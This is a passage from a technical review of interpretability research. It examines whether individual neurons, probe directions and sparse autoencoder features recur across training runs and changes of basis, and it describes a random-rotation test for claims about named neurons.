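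The rule does not require a high correlation, so some pairs could be best matches by chance. Dravid and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' values no longer came from the same positions in the text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also produced few matches. This is compatible with the high permutation correlation that Brown and colleagues found in untrained networks, because if every neuron mostly tracks brightness, almost any pairing gives a high correlation, but few neurons have a partner that correlates clearly better than the rest.

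The study also matched neurons across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, in models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens per pair of models. These families differ in architecture and training data as well as random initialization, so a neuron that recurs across them is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### How the recurring share changes with size

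Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues fit the count with a power law,

number of recurring neurons = c·N^α,

where N is the total number of neurons and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their language models range from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. Over that range the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many recurring neurons, while their share falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. The 1% to 5% found in small GPT-2 models is therefore a poor guide to a large model, quite apart from the different matching rules.

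To explain the power law, the team proposes that features compete for neurons of their own. Rank the features by usefulness, and suppose that the usefulness of feature r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r measure how well a single neuron isolates feature r from the others. The network then maximises

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since cleaning up a muddled feature helps more than polishing a clean one. At the best allocation, an extra bit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

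1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β,

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. The total of the s_r grows roughly as r₀^β, and the budget grows as N, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If a feature recurs whenever s_r passes a fixed threshold, the number of recurring neurons grows at that rate too. The measured exponents would require β to be between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes β, so it makes a power law plausible without predicting its exponent.

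It also predicts that features which already have their own neurons become cleaner as the network grows, and the data fit this prediction. In three language model families, the recurring neurons were more sharply tied to a few vocabulary items in larger models, while the other neurons stayed close to zero on the same measure. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single feature, and the share of recurring neurons that passed rose with model size. The vision test has the same weakness as Szegedy and colleagues' top images, because it covers only the extreme end of a neuron's activity.

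A case study on JavaScript avoids that weakness. Dravid and colleagues took two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B that a language model had labelled as JavaScript neurons from the texts that activated them most. One had a match in OPT and the other did not. They used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, selecting as many tokens as the JavaScript portion contained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the neuron with a match scored 0.98 and the other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a match in an independent model can help separate reliable labels from unreliable ones.

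Recurrence also depends on how a model is trained. The number of recurring neurons rose smoothly with model size in the vision family DINOv2 but not in its successor DINOv3, whose training adds constraints on the intermediate layers. Dravid and colleagues suspect those constraints caused the difference but did not test them separately.

### McCann's rotation hypothesis

Even if most neurons don't recur, the networks might still share the same features in a rotated form. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m and found that their features matched better after a rotation. McCann argues that the rotation between copies is essentially random. He also studied a two-layer model with 104,000 parameters, trained to check brackets.

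McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia and applied it to the others. In most layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector every time. He then found the orthogonal matrix R that best aligned the two copies' activation vectors. With that one correction, the reconstructions accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance.

To measure how far R turns the axes, he used

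|R − I|² = 2d − 2(R₁₁ + … + R_dd),

where |R − I| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each diagonal entry Rᵢᵢ is the cosine between an axis and its rotated version. For a random rotation these cosines average about zero, which gives a distance of √(2d), or 32 when d = 512. McCann measured 31.99. A mere reordering that moves every axis would also give 32, so he checked that possibility separately and found R no closer to a reordering than a random rotation would be.

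The architecture permits any rotation of the residual stream, so a random one is not very surprising. The average correlations are a further reason to doubt that rotation accounts for most of the difference between copies. After alignment, a feature's activity in one copy had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in another, depending on the layer. Even at 0.44, activity in one copy accounts for about 19% of the variance in the other.

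The high reconstruction scores also don't show that individual features match. In the bracket model, the autoencoder accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, almost as much as it did for the activations themselves. Much of the recovery could therefore come from lining up the directions in which activations vary most.

Another result seems to conflict with the idea that the copies differ by a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy of Pythia, the output directions, which the autoencoders use to rebuild the activations, agreed before any alignment, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave best cosines below about 0.2, even with thousands of features to choose from. McCann argues that the output directions agree while the input directions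 do not, but rotating the residual stream should rotate both.

MLP neurons provide a more direct objection to the rotation account. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect them, so two copies of a model that differed only by a rotation would have perfectly matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found nothing close to that in GPT-2. In McCann's own bracket model, the effect of removing a component from one copy correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 with the effect in another, even after he had aligned their weights. He tested no model larger than 70 million parameters, so we also don't know how well the rotation account holds in large models.

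### When training gives a neuron the same role each time

Theorists have recently studied what would make a neuron identifiable, meaning that it has the same role in every training run. Bürgin and colleagues study layers in which some connections are fixed in advance, so the neurons are no longer alike.

Suppose two neurons each receive the inputs (cat, car), and a fixed connection adds the cat input to neuron 1 and the car input to neuron 2. Neuron 1 can detect cats with learned weights of (0, 0), because the fixed connection already supplies the cat input. To detect cars instead, it needs learned weights of (−1, 1), which have length 1.41. Weight decay penalises longer weight vectors, so training favours the cat role for neuron 1 in every run.

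The data can undo this. If every photograph contains both a cat and a car or neither, the two inputs are always equal. Both neurons then receive the same signal and can compute the same functions equally easily, so the random start again determines which neuron computes which function. Bürgin and colleagues prove a general version of this for inputs that lie in a lower-dimensional space, as real data roughly do. Fixed differences between neurons matter only if they make a difference on the inputs the network receives. The same mechanism may help explain why shared early blocks brought the networks' axes together, since skip connections carry the output of those blocks forward to fixed positions. Nobody has tested this link.

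A network with more neurons than it needs can change its hidden activity in more ways without changing its function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, these changes come down to adding, duplicating and rescaling features. For example, one can add a neuron that detects cats perfectly and give it outgoing weights of zero. The neuron would pass any test of selectivity but have no effect on the network's output, so a second training run need not produce it.

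Using such additions, Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute exactly the same function, even though the similarities between activation vectors in one network are almost unrelated to those in another. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function removes this freedom, because idle neurons add weight without contributing to the function. The remaining features are weighted by how much they contribute to the function. Weight decay favors small weights in real training but doesn't guarantee the smallest ones. This is a reason to test whether a neuron affects the output before expecting to find it in another run.

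### Training the same model further

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so each neuron keeps its position and begins with its old role. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNets on new data and labelled the units with Network Dissection before and after. A little over half of the 256 units kept their concept, 139 in one case and 135 in the other. The 0.04 cut-off may exaggerate this change, as it may have done in the rotation test.

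Recent measurements in language models vary widely, largely because studies define survival differently. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) used the output layer of Llama 3.1 8B to find the token most strongly associated with each neuron, then repeated this for the instruction-tuned version. The token was the same for 75.4% of neurons. One of these, neuron 1,442 in layer 26, was labelled "dog". Forcing it to a high value made the tuned model always name dogs when asked for its favourite animal, so the neuron's effect on the output still matched its label after tuning.

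A stricter measure gives a much lower figure. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons for each of several tasks in two small language models and found that only 8% to 29% of them were the same before and after instruction tuning. A neuron can keep its top token and still drop out of the selection if other neurons become more important to the task.

Neurons that the whole model depends on seem to persist. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified three critical neurons in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and switched off the same three in the base model. The base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.5 to 51,351. The paper attributes this stability to the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the tuned model inherited these neurons from the base model. Only training a copy from new random weights could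 distinguish the two explanations. These neurons also support language in general, so the result is little evidence of whether a label such as "cats" would still fit a neuron after retraining.

Neurons show similar persistence during ordinary training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of the neurons that recurred across the models at one stage still recurred at later stages.

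Residual coordinates may be less stable early in training. McCann compared one copy of Pythia-70m at 3,000 and 143,000 training steps and found that the best-fitting rotation had a distance of 16.81 from the identity matrix. By the formula above, the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version was about 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees. The comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer. Most of training lay between them, so the result probably overstates how far a short round of fine-tuning rotates the axes.

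Few studies measure both kinds of retraining on the same scale. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) comes close, but for attention rather than neurons. It compares how much attention each token in a text receives in different models. Agreement was 0.97 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The Pythia models were tested on longer texts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the same direction as in the neuron results.

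### One set of weights or a family of models

A claim that identifies a neuron by its number is about one set of weights. It is a reasonable first guess for a fine-tuned descendant, since the same neuron may well do the same job there, but measured survival rates are too low and too varied to assume that it does. In a model trained from new random weights, the number gives no indication of what the neuron does. Claims about residual coordinates are even weaker, because models that compute the same function can use different coordinates.

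A claim about a family of models has to leave out the neuron's index and rest on several independent training runs. The 0.98 score is good evidence that unit 11,168 in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B picks out JavaScript, but that claim covers only one set of trained weights. With the match in OPT, two models support the broader claim that language models of this size develop a JavaScript neuron.

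## Replacing the neuron with a direction or a learned feature

Instead of making a claim about a numbered neuron, a researcher can make it about a direction in the layer, a subspace spanned by several directions, or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. Such a claim can survive a change of basis because it can be rewritten in the new coordinates. But someone first has to choose the direction, and that choice can be harder to reproduce than the neuron axes.

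### Reading from a direction and writing along it

Researchers use directions both to read from a layer and to change it. They read from it with a probe w, which gives w·h for each activation vector h. They push the model towards a concept by adding a steering vector v to the layer, which turns h into h + v. Researchers often call both w and v "the cat direction", although the two change in different ways when the basis changes.

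Suppose an editor replaces h with Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and undoes the change in the next layer's weights. The new probe w′ must give the old readings, so we need w′·(Dh) = w·h for every h, and the only solution is

w′ = D⁻ᵀw,

where D⁻ᵀ is the inverse of D with its rows and columns swapped. The new steering vector must move the layer to the equivalent point. Since D(h + v) = Dh + Dv, this means

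v′ = Dv.

If D is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so D⁻ᵀ = D and the two rules agree. They agree for every vector only when D is a rotation.

The matrix D = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A ReLU layer allows this edit because the edit only rescales one neuron. In the cat and car layer, the direction (1, 1) responds to both cats and cars. Applying D turns it into (0.5, 1) if it is a probe and (2, 1) if it is a steering vector, and these are about 37 degrees apart.

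| Photograph contains | h | Dh | Old reading, (1, 1)·h | New reading with (0.5, 1) | New reading with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| a car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Used as a probe, the steering vector responds four times as strongly to cats as to cars. Steering with the probe errs toward cars instead, because adding (0.5, 1) adds the full car vector but only a quarter of the cat vector.

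Deleting a direction needs both rules because the formula h − (w·h)w uses w both to read from h and as the direction to subtract. After a stretch D, in general no single vector can replace w in both places. If we keep separate vectors w and v, scaled so that w·v = 1, then h − (w·h)v works in any basis, as long as we apply D⁻ᵀ to w and D to v.

### Cosines depend on the scale of the axes

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the cosine between directions, which researchers often use to judge whether two directions mean similar things. The directions "cat plus car" (1, 1) and "cat minus car" (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Applying diag(2, 1) turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

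Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, describes this as a change of metric, meaning the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The cosine after the edit is

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD.

For a rotation, G is the identity matrix and cosines stay the same, but other invertible matrices generally change them. Cain inserted invertible matrices before the final layer of small image classifiers and undid their effect in that layer's weights. In a network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average.

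The lists of nearest neighbours changed too. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the edit, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one, and got 0.72. Cain took this to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed, but the ratio counts each replacement twice, so 0.72 corresponds to between one and two replacements out of ten. More extreme stretches changed the neighbours more. In a network for CIFAR-10, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the single nearest neighbour for 37% of images.

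How much this matters depends on where in the model the direction is. In a transformer's residual stream, normalisation divides by the vector's length, and an uneven stretch would change that length by different amounts for different inputs. The only changes to the whole stream that leave the model's outputs exactly the same are therefore rotations and a single scale shared by all coordinates, and these preserve cosines. Cain's warning applies more strongly to the hidden neurons of a ReLU layer, to attention's value vectors, and to vectors just after the normalisation gains.

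Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. If Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a data set, whitening multiplies every h by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the average the identity matrix. This removes the arbitrary stretch, so two equivalent networks give the same cosines on the same data. The axes remain arbitrary, because whitened vectors stay white after rotation by any Q, with average QIQᵀ = I. Whitening also makes the cosines depend on the data set used to compute Σ.

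### What models with identical outputs have in common

When we know D, the two rules carry a direction across. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that at the last layer such a D exists for any two models with the same outputs, even if they came from different training runs.

Let h and h* be the final hidden states of two models on the same input, both with d coordinates, and let W and W* be the matrices that turn them into output scores. Suppose that W*h* = Wh for every input, that both matrices have rank d (so they lose no information about the hidden state), and that the vectors h span the whole space. Some matrix L then undoes W*, which gives

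h* = LWh = Dh, with D = LW.

Substituting this back gives W*Dh = Wh for every h, so W*D = W. Since W has rank d, D must be invertible. If the output layer has biases, the two hidden states can also differ by a constant shift.

So a linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other. The counterpart of a probe restricted to one unit may not be restricted to one unit, because it is D⁻ᵀw, which can involve every unit. Lee and Kondor ask which families of probes are closed under these changes, meaning that each family contains the counterpart of every probe in it. Among families of continuous probes with a limited number of adjustable coefficients, these are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-1 case. This is a reason to prefer a linear probe on the whole layer to a probe on selected coordinates, at least for a claim about what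 the layer represents.

The outputs of a set of probes usually depend on only part of the hidden state. For example, the single probe (1, 1) gives the same output at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because moving along (1, −1) doesn't change its output. Lee and Kondor treat points as one point if every probe in the set gives the same output for them, and call the result the probe-visible quotient. Two models whose probes compute the same concepts have matching quotients, even when their hidden states have different sizes. They use this idea to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B.

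The theorem about identical outputs covers only the last layer. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear computations, so two networks can produce the same outputs even if no linear map relates their hidden states in those layers. The theorem also doesn't distinguish meaningful directions from others, since every direction in one network's last layer has a counterpart in the other's.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its axes

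A probe needs labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without labels. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z usually has many more coordinates than h. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most coordinates of z at zero. Each feature therefore has two vectors, a row of W_enc that reads and a column of W_dec that writes. When someone changes the network's basis by D, we can carry a trained SAE along exactly by using D⁻ᵀ on the reading vectors and D on the writing vectors.

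The sparsity penalty selects the dictionary's axes, and the result depends on the mix of inputs, not on the layer's own axes. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of z, known as the L1 penalty, and allow negative coefficients for simplicity. With the dictionary {cat, car}, a photograph of a cat has a penalty of 1, a photograph of a car has a penalty of 1, and a photograph of both has a penalty of 2. With the dictionary {cat plus car, cat minus car}, scaled to length 1, each of the three has a penalty of 1.41. The first dictionary gives a lower total penalty if cats and cars usually appear separately. The second gives a lower total if photographs of both are more than 1.41 times as common as photographs of a cat alone, assuming cars alone are as common as cats alone.

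A larger dictionary can also reduce the penalty by learning a common combination as its own feature, even when it already contains the parts. For example, if we add "cat plus car" as a third direction to the first dictionary, the penalty for a photograph with both falls from 2 to 1.41.

Standard uniqueness results for sparse coding state when data determine a dictionary up to order and scale. One version needs three conditions:

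- every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k features;
- any 2k features are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others;
- the data contain many examples of every combination of k features, with strengths that vary freely.

Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the data from k features at a time must then contain the same directions. For example, when k = 2, inputs with a cat and a car fill one plane, and inputs with a cat and a dog fill another. Pairs of features in the other dictionary span only finitely many planes, so these two must be among them, and they intersect along the cat direction.

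Real activations meet these conditions only roughly. They contain noise, nobody knows k or the right number of features, and some features always occur together. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested what happens when the second condition fails in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, summing eight of them to make each input. Twenty of the features lay in one plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time.

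If the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, no rotation Q changes their distribution, so a dictionary W_dec and its rotated version QW_dec have exactly the same expected loss. Training still returns a dictionary, but its orientation depends on the random initialization. Unequal variances do single out some axes, but rescaling the coordinates by a matrix such as diag(2, 1) changes which ones.

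The output does not show that this has happened. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred across seeds, but the features' automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### Retraining on rotated activations

Rotating the activations by R leaves the objective unchanged if we also replace W_enc with W_encRᵀ and W_dec with RW_dec, and rotate the output bias. Then z is the same for every input, and the reconstruction error has the same length. Every solution for the original activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, though a new training run won't necessarily find it.

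The starting weights are one reason that training on rotated activations may not return the rotated features. Suppose we keep the same random starting weights and use plain gradient descent. Rotating everything back shows that this is equivalent to training on the original activations from rotated starting weights. If the weights came from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance for each entry, the rotated weights are another draw from that distribution, so the rotation has the same effect on average as a new seed. If we rotate the starting weights too, training follows the rotated path, apart from rounding, and returns the rotated features.

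Adam breaks this equivalence because it adjusts its step for each coordinate separately, so training can lead to different features even when the starting weights are rotated to match. We can't derive the size of this effect from the algebra, but a small experiment could measure it by training an SAE on h and on Rh from matching starts, once with each optimiser.

A stretch is more serious because it changes the objective. After stretching by diag(2, 1), an error along the first axis is twice as long, so it contributes four times as much to the squared loss. Retraining the SAE then favors using more of its features for that axis. Rescaling one ReLU neuron can therefore change the features that an SAE learns, even when the network's function stays the same.

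### How many features return with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by their reading vectors and once by their writing vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

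Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure fell to 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more copies raised the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched features were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatches to the many local minima of the loss, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a full list of what the model uses.

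Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, which keeps the k largest coordinates of z and sets the rest to zero. In their tests, agreement fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than 42% partly because the test was easier, since only the writing vectors had to match, and partly because the dictionary was half the size. Recurrence varied widely, with just over half of the features matched in at least 95% of the other runs and about 10% matched in at most 5%.

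Their comparison on GPT-2 shows that these shares depend heavily on the choice of SAE. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
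| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The unstable features, which failed to recur, also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features barely hurt its predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them to allow for how rarely they fire. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Longer training didn't get rid of them, and they still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

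Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE run lie in much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. They take this as evidence that SAEs split a shared region along different axes each time, as in their artificial data. However, the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's (roughly 460 out of 768), so the claim that a concept lies somewhere in it is reproducible but rules out very little.

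### Attempts to make the features agree

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that were stable across training runs. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method needs several full training runs, and because it selects features that recur across them, it doesn't show that any single run can produce these features alone.

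Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With the penalty, the share of live features that matched across seeds under Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, most of the features died. At one setting, 1,699 of the 16,384 survived. The matching features went from under 2% of the full dictionary (at most about 330) to 35% of the survivors (about 600), so their number grew far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better dictionary size. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features.

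Initialisation also affected the results in their experiments on handwritten digits. When each feature started with the same vector for reading and writing, and the writing vectors were kept at length 1, the share of features with a similar writing vector in another run rose from 4% to 48%. Only 1.7% passed the strict test, which requires both vectors to match. Adding the weight penalty raised that to 22.5% of live features. Comparing only the writing vectors can therefore make features look much more consistent across runs than comparing both.

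### The case for keeping the neurons

An SAE also only approximates the model's activations, and the model may depend on information in the reconstruction error. An analysis that uses the MLP neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

The usual argument for SAEs is that a computation spreads over too many neurons to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* attributes this impression partly to where earlier studies measured. In the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the paper compares the neurons just after the nonlinearity with the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. On four sets of sentences that test subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

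To test a circuit, the researchers replaced every unit outside it with its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right form of the verb. They also replaced only the units in the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The researchers attribute the advantage of neurons over output coordinates to the neurons' privileged axes.

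That result required changing the method as well as the location. When the team estimated each unit's importance with Integrated Gradients, a common method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when the team used RelP, which makes the estimate by replacing the nonlinear steps with linear approximations. How compact a basis looks therefore depends on the method used to search it. The tests also use short, formulaic sentences, and a small circuit doesn't imply that each neuron in it has one meaning.

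Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the stronger claim that most neurons have one main meaning. In an essay of 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for neurons with several unrelated meanings. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he can now use his tools to find one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, the figure for the whole model was 1.7%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives a preliminary estimate that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole seems to mean one sign of a neuron's activation.

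Cammarata's best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, apparently the same 4e:55 that Olah and colleagues described. He says it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If he's right, the neuron has a single meaning that the earlier researchers missed. The cat legs in their account fit his explanation less obviously.

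Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. The standard matters for cases like the language neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one meaning with offshoots, but the neuron would fail a strict test of the label "iy". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. A technical paper is still to come.

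Even if the 90% figure is correct, it would favour the neuron axes only if the same procedure found single meanings less often along rotated axes. A clear label also doesn't show that the neuron is needed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that separate subsets of a neuron group can often change the same answer.

### Splitting one neuron into parts

Some methods keep the neuron but divide its weights. ROTATE, by Avrahamy and colleagues, searches near a neuron's weight vector w for a vector v with high kurtosis over the vocabulary. With scores z = vU, where U is the unembedding matrix, it minimises

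−λ log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The cosine keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance. The method produces v by reflecting w, and a suitable reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length. So ROTATE searches for one direction at a time and, despite its name, does not rotate the layer's axes.

After each search, it hides the vocabulary items that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The directions it finds are called vocabulary channels. Together they rebuild the neuron's weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

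To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write examples that fit the channel's description and examples that didn't, then checked whether the first set activated the neuron more. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for the better of two SAE baselines and 25% for a random baseline. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 46%, 34% and 17%. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct activations, while the comparison used them to decompose weights.

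Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE finds the same channels from different random starts, which SAEs often fail to do. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the method, because U rotates too, but moving the final normalisation gains into U changes the scores. The method also assumes that the vocabulary is the right reference for meaning, which is more plausible near the output than in early layers.

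In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split a neuron in a vision model into subunits that add up to it exactly. They take the image regions that activate the neuron most and record how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to each response. They then group similar contribution patterns and build one subunit per group. If a previous-layer unit matters mainly to one group, they assign its whole weight to that group's subunit. They divide the remaining weights equally among the subunits.

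The vectors in the split add up to exactly w by construction, so the split cannot harm the model's accuracy. Evidence for a particular split must come from how coherent the subunits are, because any vectors that add up to w would preserve accuracy equally well. That coherence depends on the images and the grouping method.

Using a direction or a learned feature instead of a neuron replaces the dependence on the network's axes with a dependence on other choices, which a researcher has to report along with the finding.

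| The claim names | What this fixes | What the researcher must choose or record |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron | the axis on which the nonlinearity acts | the weights file, and the sign if the neuron is gated |
| a probe direction | the readings on every input, if w becomes D⁻ᵀw | the labelled examples and how the probe was trained |
| a steering vector | the effect of adding it, if v becomes Dv | its strength and where to add it |
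| a subspace | a region, without axes inside it | its dimension and how to measure overlap |
| an SAE feature | a reading and a writing vector in one trained dictionary | the dictionary itself, its size, the sparsity rule, the data and the seed |
| a ROTATE channel | one part of a neuron's weights | the vocabulary as reference, λ, the hiding rule and the treatment of gains |
| a DUNE subunit | a share of a neuron's input that adds up exactly | the images and the grouping method |

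## How to test a finding about a named neuron

A researcher who reports that neuron 137 encodes cats can be wrong in several ways. Random axes might detect cats just as well, the label might change with the test images, the network might not use the neuron, or other neurons might do the same job. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only recorded activations, because they take little work and can refute a finding before anyone intervenes on the network.

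### Comparing the neuron with randomly rotated units

The random-rotation null is the distribution of the best unit's score when the layer's axes point in random directions. To estimate it, we record the layer's activation vectors on a set of test inputs, multiply them by a random orthogonal matrix, score every rotated unit on the concept, and keep the highest score. We repeat this with many random matrices. Rotation doesn't change how well the layer's activations distinguish inputs, as Bau and colleagues note, so a difference in scores can come only from the axes.

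Every rotation of the layer should be equally likely, as in *Soft Matching Distance*. One way to draw a rotation matrix is to fill a d × d table with independent Gaussian numbers, then go through the rows in order, making each one perpendicular to the rows before it and scaling it to length 1.

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and neuron 137 is the best of them at detecting cats, with an accuracy of 91%. The researcher draws 199 rotations. In three of them, the best of the 512 rotated units reaches 91% or more. The p-value is

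p = (1 + 3)/(199 + 1) = 0.02.

The added 1s count the original axes as one more set alongside the 199 rotated ones. If the original axes were no different from random ones, they would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200, and would come in the top four only 2% of the time. The estimate is rough because only three rotations reached 91%. The true share of rotations that reach it could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 4%.

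This comparison is fair because it takes the best of 512 units on both sides. If the researcher compared neuron 137 with only unit 137 of each rotation, the neuron would score higher almost every time even if the original axes were random, and p would be near 1/200. The researcher also has to repeat any other choice made in finding the neuron in each rotation. Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds per neuron, so anyone running a rotation test on their cat neuron should try 20 thresholds per rotated unit.

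A search over many concepts needs a further correction. A researcher who tests all 1,197 Broden concepts and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm needs p below about 0.00004 for each concept. With 199 rotations, p cannot go below 0.005, and getting below 0.00004 takes nearly 24,000 rotations. If the scores are comparable across concepts, it takes less computation to record the highest score over all units and concepts in each rotation, and compare these scores with the highest score on the original axes.

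*In Search of Grandmother Cells* looked for neurons tied to single diagnostic codes in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It tested the best neuron–code pair for each of four hospital prediction tasks, and two of the four were significant after a correction for the number of pairs. The null hypothesis was that no neuron has a preferred code and no code has a preferred neuron. The test also assumed that scores are independent, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper did not test whether the neuron axes matter, so a unit from a randomly rotated basis might have passed the same test.

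The test also needs to account for the neurons' variances. Suppose we multiply the cat neuron's output by 100 in the cat and car layer, a rescaling that a ReLU layer permits. After a 45-degree rotation, the cat signal dominates both units. Each unit's value is about 70 when there is a cat and within 1 of zero when there isn't, so each detects cats with 100% accuracy, up from 75% before the rescaling. The original neuron detects cats exactly as well as before, but it no longer beats the rotated units.

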